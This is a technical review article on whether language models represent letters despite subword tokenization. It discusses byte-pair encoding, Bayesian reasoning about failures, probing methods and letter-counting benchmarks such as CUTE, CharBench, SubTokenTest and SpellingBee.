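# Tokenization as a confound: what spelling and letter-counting failures show about character representations in language models

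## Tokens, letters and the inference from failure to absence

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into subword tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are usually several letters long. The model receives each token as a single number, not as a sequence of letters. Until recently, many models also miscounted the letters in common words, the r's in "strawberry" being the best-known case. These two facts alone do not show that such a model has no internal representation of letters, though it is easy to draw that conclusion.

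legoktm (2024), in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, comes close to that conclusion, telling readers that the model has no access to individual characters. As a description of the input, this is right. As a description of the vectors inside the model it would need further evidence, and a wrong count supplies less of that evidence than one might expect. The inference at issue runs: the model fails a task about characters, therefore it lacks character representations. Its strength depends on what else could have made the model fail.

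### From text to token embeddings

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from a data-compression method because translation systems of the time had lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled names, compounds and other words outside the list poorly. The algorithm first splits each word in a training text into single characters plus an end-of-word marker. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. The designer chooses the number of merges, and the size of the vocabulary is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

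Their toy example has a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm joins r to the end-of-word marker, then l to o, then "lo" to w, then e to the symbol for a final r. To cut a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. "Lower", which is not in the dictionary, comes out as "low" and "er".

Because merges follow frequency, common words tend to become one token and rare words several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives "trumpet" as a single token and "flugelhorn" as four. The same word can also have more than one token number. In Cook's example, "world" is token 1917 in mid-sentence, and "World" is token 10343 at the start of a sentence. Segmentation, the way a tokenizer cuts a string, also depends on the order of the merges. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*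 (Sato and Sasano, 2026) gives the example of "abcd", which becomes "a" and "bcd" if the merge of b with c ranks above the merge of c with d, and "ab" and "cd" if the ranking is reversed.

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "bel" and "ievable". Each piece has a number in the vocabulary, and that number does not encode the spelling. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives 30,642 and 1,634 as the numbers for the two pieces of "Tokenization" in the older model GPT-2. Nobody could work out the letters from those numbers without the vocabulary list.

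The model uses the token's number to look up its token embedding, a learned vector that represents the token at the input and is the same in every context. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and typical embeddings at hundreds to thousands of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, so the vector for "cat" is closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "democracy". The network's layers then update the vector at each position using the surrounding text. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

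No step in this chain gives the model the letters of "ievable", so any information its vectors contain about a token's letters must come from training. Models do learn some of this information. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, could tell from the token embeddings of several models which letters a token contains.

### The steps of counting a letter

To count the three e's in "unbelievable" from its tokens, a model has to recover the letters of each token, including repeats, since "ievable" contains two e's. It has to match those letters against the target letter, which appears in the prompt as a separate token. It then has to add the counts across tokens, 0 for "un", 1 for "bel" and 2 for "ievable", and output the total.

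*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) poses the task as a bare sentence to complete, "The number of p's in apple is". The next token is the answer, so the model has to work it out in a single forward pass, one run through the network with no written intermediate steps. The answers 1, 2 and 3 are equally common in the test set, so a model with no information about letters could still score a third by always giving the same number.

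A fault at any step can produce the same wrong answer. This table gives one invented fault for each step, and each fault leads to a count of two e's in "unbelievable" instead of three.

| Step at fault | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering letters | The vectors hold nothing about letters; the model falls back on a number common in such sentences | 2 |
| Keeping repeats | The vectors hold which letters occur, but not how often: 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
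| Matching the target | The model misses the e in "bel": 0 + 0 + 2 | 2 |
| Adding | The model has 0, 1 and 2, and gives the largest instead of the sum | 2 |
| Output | Middle layers favour 3; later layers push 2 above it | 2 |

Only the first row describes a model without character representations. The second describes a model with some character content but not enough, so it helps to distinguish three kinds. Presence is which letters a token contains, which for "ievable" are a, b, e, i, l and v. Count is how many of each it contains, here two e's and one of each other letter. Position is the order of the letters. Position determines count, and count determines presence, but the reverse is not true. For example, "bat" and "tab" have the same letter counts but different orders. Counting letters across a word requires only the counts for each token, whereas spelling the word requires positions.

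Kaushal and Mahowald tested for the presence of characters, while *SubTokenTest* (2026) describes a test for counts, with one number for each character, on every layer of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A good result on the presence test would not settle the second row of the table.

Character information in a model can also be described as encoded, used or expressed. It is encoded if a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's vectors as input, can recover it. It is used if changing it changes the output, and expressed if the answer reflects it. In the last row of the table, the correct count is encoded but not expressed.

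*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) gives a short proof that tokenization does not rule out exact letter counting. A string is its tokens' strings joined end to end, so each occurrence of a letter falls inside exactly one token, and the letter's total is the sum of its counts in each token. Since the vocabulary is finite, a lookup table could in principle hold the count of every letter in every token. For 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table would hold 2.6 million small numbers, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a current model. The proof shows only that a model could represent such a table. Whether training ever produces one is an empirical question, and Boman reports no experiments.

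### How far a failure should move anyone

The inference can be put in Bayesian form. Take two hypotheses, that the character representation is absent and that it is present but hard for the task to reach. After a failure, the odds between them are

odds after = odds before × P(failure if absent) ÷ P(failure if present).

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a model without character representations fails a counting task with probability 0.95, and a model that has them in a form that is hard to access fails with probability 0.80. The likelihood ratio is about 1.19. Someone who began at even odds should raise their probability of absence from 50% to about 54% after seeing a failure, so the failure is only weak evidence of absence.

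The conclusion here depends mostly on the figure of 0.80, which is set so high largely because of tokenization. A confound is a factor that produces the same observation as the hypothesis under test. Tokenization can cause a wrong count by keeping letters out of the model's vectors, which is the hypothesis. It can also cause a wrong count when the letters are in the vectors, because they are packed several to a token and a counting procedure has to unpack them first.

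Now suppose the model fails a different task, one that a model with the representation would fail only 10% of the time and a model without it would still fail 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, which moves even odds to a probability of about 90% that the representation is absent. The two failures together give about 92%, if they are independent given whether the model has the representation. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second task, because the representation would normally be enough to pass it.

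A hundred wrong counts are a hundred separate pieces of evidence, at 1.19 each, only if the failures are independent. If the fault lies in the adding step, it will recur on word after word, and the hundredth failure will add almost nothing to the first few. A failure that does not involve the same steps would be more informative.

A hard task like this is also far more informative when the model passes than when it fails. On the same invented numbers, a model with the representation passes the counting task 20% of the time and a model without it passes 5% of the time. A pass is therefore four times as likely if the model has the representation, and it raises a 50% prior probability that the model has it to 80%.

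### Competence, performance and task demands

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, since they cannot directly inspect people's minds. The usual terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished competence from performance in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the distinction to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, while a well-prepared student may panic and perform badly.

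They object that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction, suspecting that good performance has no competence behind it but treating bad performance as proof that competence is missing. They call the second habit auxiliary oversight and distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent system fail.

Auxiliary task demands, the most familiar of the three, are abilities that a question requires but that have nothing to do with the one under test. Test-time bottlenecks limit how much computation the model can do before it answers, so a model that must answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out its steps. Mechanistic interference occurs when one process in the network disrupts another that would have given the right result. Their example comes from small networks trained on modular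 addition, where memorised answers still spoiled the results for a time after a general method for adding had formed. Letter counting is open to all three kinds of failure because the model must count the letters as well as identify them, it often has to answer immediately, and a competing process may produce a different number.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much a test's extra demands affect performance. They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, pairs of tests for the same ability, one more demanding than the other. The abilities were analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning (problems with a tempting wrong answer), word prediction and judgments of grammar. In one kind of pair, the more demanding test required the model to produce an answer freely, while the other only required it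 to rank given answers by probability. In the second kind, the more demanding test asked the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences is more grammatical, while the other directly measured which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

Models generally scored lower on the more demanding test, and the gap between the two tests tended to shrink as models grew. The interaction between model size and type of test was statistically significant in three of the four domains, all but reflective reasoning. Pythia, one of the five model families, hardly showed the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction throughout its training, and the ability appeared earlier on the less demanding test. None of these tasks involved letters, so the sizes of the gaps do not carry over to letter counting, but the direction probably does. A wrong count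 from a small model is therefore probably weaker evidence of absence than the same wrong count from a large one, because task demands lower small models' scores more.

Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on what the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank distinguish demands from difficulty using arithmetic, where larger numbers make the test harder and putting the sums in a story adds a demand. Adding across tokens is part of the ability to count letters, so a model that fails at this step has failed a test of counting. The same step is auxiliary when the question is whether the model represents letters. Much of the disagreement about letter counting seems to come from switching between these two questions.

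Counting has also figured in a dispute over letter-string analogies. Models did worse on these analogies when experimenters shuffled the alphabet, and some researchers concluded that the models lacked analogical competence. According to Millière and Rathkopf, others replied that the shuffled version required the models to count positions in the new alphabet, which models do unreliably.

A sceptic could fairly object that merely naming an auxiliary factor makes competence impossible to refute, since some factor can always be blamed. Millière and Rathkopf require that the factor actually degrade performance and that it be conceptually independent of the ability in question. The first condition can be tested by removing the factor. If the model still fails, that factor no longer explains the failure, and the case that the model lacks the ability is stronger. The 10% task in the previous section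 is such a case.

Tokenization doesn't fit the scheme well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it with prompt format, context length and output constraints among the factors on which performance can depend. But a clumsy prompt affects performance only on that occasion and leaves the model's competence unchanged. Tokenization also applied throughout training, so it may have shaped what the model could learn about letters. Calling it an auxiliary factor assumes that the model did learn about them, which is the point in dispute.

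Boman proposes to localise errors by changing one stage of the process, running the rest as before, and comparing error rates. One could feed the model a different valid segmentation of the same string, copy a hidden state from one run into another, or place the correct sequence of letters in the text before the model answers. If errors fall, the system is sensitive to that intervention. Boman adds that the stage is not necessarily the only cause, since a change early on alters everything after it. Typing spaces between the letters of a word changes the string as well as its tokens, so a better score afterwards cannot be attributed to segmentation alone.

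### What a probe can establish

The other way to look beyond the model's output is to examine its vectors directly. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Without changing the model, researchers collect its vectors for many inputs and label each one with a property, such as whether the token contains an e. They train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector, then test it on new examples. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the vector's entries. A non-linear probe has hidden layers and can detect more complicated patterns.

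High accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. The linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

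Every token has its own embedding, so a large enough probe could memorise the letters of each token even if the embeddings were random. A letter probe's success is therefore informative only on tokens outside its training set, where it must rely on some regularity in the vectors. Even then, the regularity may not be about letters. Sato and Sasano point out that long tokens are more likely than short ones to contain any given letter, so a probe that detects length will perform better than chance.

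A failed probe is also inconclusive. The property may be present in a form too complex for that probe, or the probe may have had too few training examples. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken low scores to mean either that the information is missing or that it is not in a usable form. An account of letter counting needs to distinguish between these possibilities.

The most serious limit is that the information a probe extracts may play no part in what the model does, because the probe is a separate program, trained after the model and for another purpose. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed the directions in the vectors from which linear probes could read a property, then checked whether BERT still predicted words as well as before. A probe could tell whether a word began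 a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after.

For fine-grained parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was similar, at 89.5%, but removing this information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Some of that drop came from general damage to the representation, since removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for the task.

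*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found that the original removal method was imprecise and that two newer methods did better on the control tests. This casts doubt mainly on the large drops, which may come partly from the removal of other information. Removing too much would not as easily explain a case in which nothing dropped. For that case, Elazar and colleagues caution that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them at the layer where the team intervened. Whether a model uses information depends on the layer and the task, so a model might use a token's letters when it spells a word but not when it counts them.

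## Letter-counting errors and the strawberry question

During 2024 the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" became the standard example of an easy task that language models got wrong. The answer is three, but Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) recall in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that even the largest models kept answering two. People began trying the question on each new model. The usual explanation is that models never see letters. In Exame's *Por que a IA do Google não consegue soletrar 'Google'* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial says that a model that receives "the" has an encoding of what the word means, but does not see T, H and E separately.

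If the model's vectors held nothing about letters either, its wrong answers ought to look like guesses, and for the most part they don't.

### Which letters models miscount

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, a December 2024 study by Tairan Fu and four colleagues, provides the most detailed early record of letter-counting errors. They gave eight models 10,000 words drawn at random from a list of about a third of a million. Six of the models had open weights (three Llama models from Meta, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral, and Google's Gemma-2-9B), and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model had to list every letter in a word with its count. The prompt contained one solved example, "strawberry" with three r's.

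GPT-4o did best, getting 17% of the words wrong. The four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters got between 63% and 74% wrong, and Mixtral-8x7B did worst despite being larger than those four. The scoring was strict, since a wrong count for any letter made the whole word wrong. A model that counts each letter correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would fail about 15% of words that have eight different letters.

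Most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word. Models usually counted letters that occur once correctly, but error rates rose steeply for letters that occur two or three times, and most of those wrong answers were too low. Models also seldom listed letters that the word does not contain, which would be hard to do without some knowledge of its spelling. Listing the letters of "unbelievable", for example, requires leaving out 18 of the 26 letters in the alphabet.

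Fu and colleagues then looked for properties of words that correlate with errors. They used the Spearman correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and is near 0 when two rankings are unrelated. For word frequency, it was between -0.05 and 0.02 across the eight models. Common words were therefore no easier than rare ones, which is surprising if models learn spellings from frequent exposure to words. However, words that are spelled out teach spelling more directly, and a common word isn't necessarily spelled out often. For the average frequency of a word's tokens, the correlation was between -0.08 and -0.15. Fu and colleagues treat this as no effect. With 10,000 words, the effect is probably real and in the expected direction, but it is small.

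Errors correlated most strongly with the number of repeated letters (total letters minus distinct letters), at 0.45 to 0.72. The number of letters had the next strongest correlation for most models, at 0.40 to 0.59, though some of that comes from the strict scoring, since longer words offer more chances for a mistake. The correlation with the number of tokens was only 0.14 to 0.30.

From this they conclude that the main problem is the counting itself and that tokenization plays no fundamental role. Their best evidence comes from letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Error rates were similar whether both occurrences fell inside one token or in two different tokens, which suggests that the exact position of the token boundaries matters little. But all eight models read tokens in every trial, so the comparison does not show that tokenization itself matters little. Testing that would require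 giving the same models the letters separately.

### How a model could arrive at two

Rabe and colleagues show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits the bare word "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to Fu and colleagues. A model that knew which letters each token contains, but not how many of each, would count one r in "berry" instead of two. If it added up its counts for each token, it would get two r's in "strawberry" instead of three.

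| Tokens | Total from presence only | Total from counts |
|---|---|---|
| "str", "aw", "berry" | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 |
| "st", "raw", "berry" | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| " strawberry", one token with its leading space | 1 | 3 |

Both splits lead to the familiar wrong answer of two. Capitals and punctuation change where the word is split, but in the variants that GPT-4's tokenizer splits, the double r stays within one token ("ERRY" in capitals), so a model that knows only whether each token contains an r would still count two.

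The last row of the table is a problem for this explanation. The question usually has a space before "strawberry", which GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes with the word as a single token. A model that represented only which letters a token contains, and not how many times each occurs, would count one r, not two. The comparison of doubled letters is also evidence against this as a general explanation. Such a model would miscount a letter that occurs twice in one token but correctly count a letter that occurs once in each of two tokens, whereas real models did about equally badly at both. Two separate faults, one in representing repeated letters and one in adding counts across tokens, could produce the same error rate by coincidence, but that explanation is less simple.

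So losing repeats is only a possible explanation for the answer "two". Fu and colleagues mention two others. The model may have the right count for each token but fail to add them, or it may favour 0 and 1 because most letters occur zero times or once in most words. The model might also have picked up "two" from text about whether "berry" is spelled with one r or two. The answer alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

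### Tests of letter editing

Shin and Kaneko (2024) nearly state in their title, *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, the inference that models lack character knowledge because they fail at character tasks. They tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral 7B on six tasks with text from Wikipedia, using 100 prompts for each. The models had to find words with a given letter, insert, delete or replace letters, rearrange a word's letters, and count letters. They were also given a version of each task that used words in a sentence instead of letters in a word. People scored close to 1 on everything.

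The table gives the range of scores across the four models. Rearranging and counting are scored by accuracy and the other tasks by F-score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of all right answers that the model gives.

| Task | With letters | With words |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 0.46–0.64 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Inserting | 0.27–0.44 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Deleting | 0.28–0.40 | 0.53–0.60 |
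| Replacing | 0.39–0.77 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Rearranging | 0.88–0.93 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Counting | 0.51–0.63 | 0.91–0.98 |

Insertion and deletion tasks are poor evidence of how models represent letters. Many of the prompts specify a position by number, such as the third letter from the end, and the models did badly at this even when the items were whole words, which they receive as units. Shin and Kaneko note this and suspect a weakness more general than tokenization.

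The replacement and counting tasks are better evidence that models have difficulty with letters. The models handled the word versions almost perfectly, so they understood the instructions, but they found the letter versions much harder. However, poor scores on these tasks do not show that the models know nothing about letters. When told to replace every h with x in "He has three children", GPT-4 changed "He", "has" and "children" and missed only "three". Over the whole task, most of the changes it made were correct, though it missed more than half of those it should have made. A model whose vectors held no information about letters could not pick the right words, let alone the right places in them.

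The rearranging result fits the paper's title least well. An answer counted as correct if it used the same letters the same number of times, whether or not it was a real word, and the models managed this about nine times in ten. This seems to require exact letter counts. Shin and Kaneko attribute the result to anagrams in the training data and note that the models did worse on long and unfamiliar words. A model can also pass without any letter knowledge when a word has several tokens, since swapping whole tokens ("berrystraw") keeps every letter. The high score is therefore weaker evidence of letter knowledge than it looks. Even so, Shin and Kaneko's conclusion that models "utterly fail" to show an understanding of character composition is too strong for their results. They also never asked the models to spell a word, which is the most direct test.

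A written Korean character is a block of two or more letters. In their Korean tests, three of the models counted whole characters correctly 38% to 49% of the time, but letters within the characters only 15% to 27% of the time. The standard computer encoding gives each block a single code, so a model that read Korean one character at a time would still not receive the individual letters. Removing subword tokens would therefore not by itself solve the problem of counting letters in Korean.

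### Models that can spell a word but not edit it

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) did ask models to spell. It tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, most of which are single tokens. Each prompt began with four solved examples. In the spelling task, the model had to write a word with spaces between its letters. Other tasks were to turn spaced letters back into a word, say whether a word contains a given letter, judge which of two words is closer in spelling to a third, and insert, delete, substitute or swap letters. As in Shin and Kaneko's study, most tasks also had a version that used words in a sentence instead of letters in a word.

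The models spelled very well and were almost as good at turning spaced letters back into words. They were much less accurate at saying whether a word contains a given letter, although they did well at saying whether a sentence contains a given word. Most judged similarity of spelling at or below chance, and only Command-R+ (from Cohere) and Llama 3 did clearly better. The models were also far worse at editing letters than words, with the largest gap, 72.8 percentage points, for Command-R+ on insertion.

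The strongest behavioural evidence that letter information is not missing is that a model can correctly spell a single-token word and then be wrong about whether it contains an e. To spell the word, the model has to produce every letter in order, including repeats, from a single token ID, so missing information cannot explain the later error. The two tasks use the information differently. The model spells one letter per forward pass and can read the letters it has already written, but it has to answer a yes-or-no question at once.

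Correct spelling is evidence that a model stores knowledge of a word's letters, even if it has only memorised which string of spaced letters follows each common word. Edman and colleagues suspect something similar, that spelling resembles the models' training data and the other tasks do not. That would explain why the knowledge transfers so badly. Memorisation would also limit how far the result extends. On a Russian version of the benchmark, most of the models spelled much worse, so good spelling of common English words does not guarantee good spelling elsewhere.

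Edman and colleagues also ran the letter tasks on random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". Because such strings rarely occur in text, tokenizers split them into pieces averaging 1.6 letters, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words. Models did at least as well on the random strings as on the words in every task except turning letters back into a word, where they sometimes added vowels and made "conquer" out of "c q n r w". This suggests that long tokens make letters harder to work with. But the random strings also lack meaning and a familiar spelling that the model could use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

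### Counts and positions

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) examined the disagreement over segmentation with a much larger test. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, spread evenly across those lengths, and generated questions whose answers a short program can check. Two tasks require counting either the occurrences of a given character or the number of different characters in the string. The other two require finding the position of a character's first or last occurrence.

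Across seven models, average accuracy was 77.3% for counting a given character, 48.0% for counting different characters, 43.6% for finding the first occurrence and 32.4% for finding the last. GPT-4o led on all four tasks, scoring 89.5% on counting a given character. That task, which is the one in the strawberry question, was therefore the easiest of the four. It is also the easiest to guess, because most letters in a short word occur once and a model that always answered "1" would often be correct. Mistral-7B seems to have done something similar. It scored 71.7% on counting a given character but no more than 31% on any other task, and its accuracy fell more steeply than any other model's as the true count rose.

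Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the word and its tokens. For counting a given character, the number of tokens hardly mattered, with a correlation of -0.05 on average and 0.01 for GPT-4o. The true count mattered more, at -0.31 on average, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding on repeated letters. For finding positions, the number of tokens again hardly mattered, but the length of the token containing the target did. For GPT-4o, that length had the strongest correlation of any property on both position tasks, at -0.25 and -0.26.

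This helps explain the conflicting claims about tokenization. Counting a letter requires only its total in each token, while finding its position depends on the order of letters within the token, and longer tokens have more positions to confuse. The effect is modest, since a correlation of -0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right. Token length also tends to rise with word length, which could explain part of the correlation. As in the earlier study, every model received every string as tokens, so a weak correlation with the number of tokens doesn't show how much reading tokens reduces accuracy overall.

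Uzan and Pinter also found hardly any overlap between models in their errors on counting a given character, although most models shared many errors on finding its last occurrence. The low overlap in counting errors points to peculiarities of each model, since we would expect more agreement if particular words were intrinsically uncountable from tokens. One model's viral miscount is therefore a poor guide to how another model will do on the same word.

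### Practical tasks and written reasoning

*SubTokenTest* tries to address the complaint that nobody needs a language model to count the r's in "strawberry". It has 1,700 test items across ten practical tasks, which include writing a text as a log of single keystrokes, applying ciphers, masking digits in card numbers, aligning tables and reading game boards drawn in text characters. In many of these tasks, a token may cover several table cells or board squares, just as "berry" covers several letters.

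Answering without long reasoning, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 turned text into keystrokes correctly 90% and 86% of the time, but both scored 0% on the reverse task, working out the final text from a log of keystrokes. Joining letters into words is probably not the whole difficulty, since the models that Edman and colleagues tested did that almost as well as they spelled words. The reverse task also involves keeping track of deletions.

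Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did far better. GPT-5 scored 99% and 100% on the two keystroke tasks, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, scored 95% and 94%. In a task that requires spotting the differences between two pictures made of text characters, the F-score was 0.07 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.97 for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning texts show that the models do this by breaking tokens into single characters and then working on those. This takes many more tokens, though. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,700 per item on the picture task, compared with about 1,300 for DeepSeek-V3.

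The amount of reasoning a model is allowed also affects its accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini exactly restored 47% of texts with garbled characters at its high reasoning setting and 20% at its low one. Both settings use the same model, so the drop cannot come from a difference in what it has learned about letters. But a small 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved on sequence conversion only up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse beyond that. On most tasks, it did no better than the comparable model without reasoning.

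In *SubTokenTest*, the linear probe for character counts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an F-score well above that of a control trained on shuffled labels (about 0.16). This held for ordinary words, misspelled words, and random letters and symbols. For whole strings, the F-score was low at the input, where the last token's vector holds nothing about earlier tokens, but it rose sharply within the first two or three layers. The same model wrote only 2% of the keystroke logs correctly. The two figures are not directly comparable, because logs are long and a single mistake makes one wrong. Still, the results show that a model can fail almost completely at a letter task while its vectors contain a good deal of information about letters.

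### Current models and the contaminated question

None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6, so the evidence about the newest models in late 2026 comes mainly from individual conversations. Because people post the failures and not the many correct answers, these reports are useless for estimating error rates, though they do show that the errors still occur.

In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly when asked directly about "strawberry" but still made errors on small variations. Google's Gemini miscounted when the word had an extra r and the prompt included a distracting remark in brackets, and made-up words also caused errors. They say they selected the examples from a few attempts. In April 2026, the ChatGPT account on X announced that the model could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar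 la sencilla prueba* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5, which counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. Another user had received the answer "one". Exame reports that a month later, Google's AI-written search summary counted two p's in "Google".

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 case, captured on video, in which ChatGPT's voice mode says that "seventeen" has three e's, spells it correctly as s-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n, and then repeats that it has three. Since the spelling was correct, the error must come from the counting or from a tendency to stick to an answer already given. The voice mode said it ran on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. A wrong answer from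 a well-known product may therefore be weak evidence of what its maker's best model can do.

Given this evidence and the benchmark scores, it is most likely that large models rarely fail short letter tasks when they write out the letters and work through them, but that models still miscount some ordinary words when they answer immediately.

A correct answer about "strawberry" is now very weak evidence that a model represents letters. Rabe and colleagues present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers have explicitly trained recent models on the question. TechRadar similarly interprets the failure on "cranberry" as a sign that developers fixed particular cases, though one attempt at each word is weak evidence. A model can also learn the answer without deliberate training, because the question and its answer have been widespread on the web since 2024. It can learn that "3"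 follows this question as it learns any other fact, without representing any letters.

In the invented figures used earlier, a model with character representations was four times as likely to pass a counting task as a model without them. If both models have memorised the answer, both pass nearly every time, so the ratio falls to about 1 and a pass barely changes the odds that a model has character representations. Memorising can also cause failures. A model that has memorised "3" for "strawberry" may give the same answer for "strawberrry", which has four r's, even if it could otherwise have counted them.

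Changing the word helps only until the new word becomes famous too, and articles have now covered "cranberry" as well. Made-up words avoid that problem but bring back another, because a tokenizer usually splits an unfamiliar string into more and shorter pieces than a common word. Questions generated in bulk from ordinary text, as in Uzan and Pinter's test, are harder to memorise and keep the kind of tokens that models normally process.

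## Probing token embeddings for letters

A model may answer correctly about "strawberry" from memory, or wrongly for any of several reasons, so researchers have also looked for letter information directly in the model's vectors. Token embeddings are the natural place to start because any letter information they contain was there before the model's layers processed the question. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which gives a probe tens of thousands of examples.

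Two early studies found considerable letter information in embeddings. A 2026 re-examination confirmed this but lowered the best-known figure and traced part of the information to cues such as token length and word endings.

### Spelling a token from its embedding

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. The probe, SpellingBee, is a small character-level language model. For "cats", it must predict c from the token's embedding, then a from the embedding and the c, and so on. Each prediction uses the correct earlier letters during training, but only the letters the probe has already produced during testing. The embeddings stay fixed throughout.

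The SpellingBee probe was tested on GPT-2 Medium, two sizes of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), and AraBERT, an Arabic model. For each model, the probe was trained on 32,000 tokens and tested on 1,000 others chosen at random, and the results were averaged over ten such splits. The main measure was exact match, the share of test tokens that the probe spelled without error.

A random split makes this test too easy, because training a probe on "dog" helps it with "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore repeated the experiment with two filters on the training data. One removed the 20 tokens whose embeddings were most similar to each test token's. The stricter one also removed every token that shares a dictionary form, or lemma, with a test token.

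| Exact match | RoBERTa Base | RoBERTa Large | GPT-2 Medium | AraBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.3% | 31.8% | 32.9% | 40.9% |
| Without similar tokens | 15.7% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 21.9% |
| Also without shared lemmas | 15.7% | 17.7% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Random vectors as control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The control trained SpellingBee on random vectors instead of embeddings. SpellingBee then produced English-looking strings, such as "promoters" for "break", but never spelled a test token correctly. Real embeddings must therefore contain some spelling information that carries over to tokens outside the training set. The filters cut the scores by 42% to 52%, so much of the unfiltered result came from training tokens closely related to the test tokens. The scores under the strictest filter, 16% to 20%, are therefore a better guide than the unfiltered ones.

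Exact match is a strict measure, since a probe that got each letter of a five-letter token right 71% of the time, independently, would spell only 18% of such tokens perfectly. Many of SpellingBee's errors were near misses, such as "breach" for "break", "Redd" for "Reed" and "Cople" for "Copy". Others were not close, such as "DEFIC" for "CLOSE". The probe spelled most tokens of two to four characters when its training data was unfiltered, but once similar tokens were removed from that data, it could spell hardly any tokens of six or more characters.

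A correct spelling does not prove that the embedding holds every letter. SpellingBee learns English spelling patterns from its 32,000 training tokens, and few continuations are possible after "dicti". The control shows that these patterns alone are not enough, but they might be enough when combined with an embedding that narrows the choice to a handful of words.

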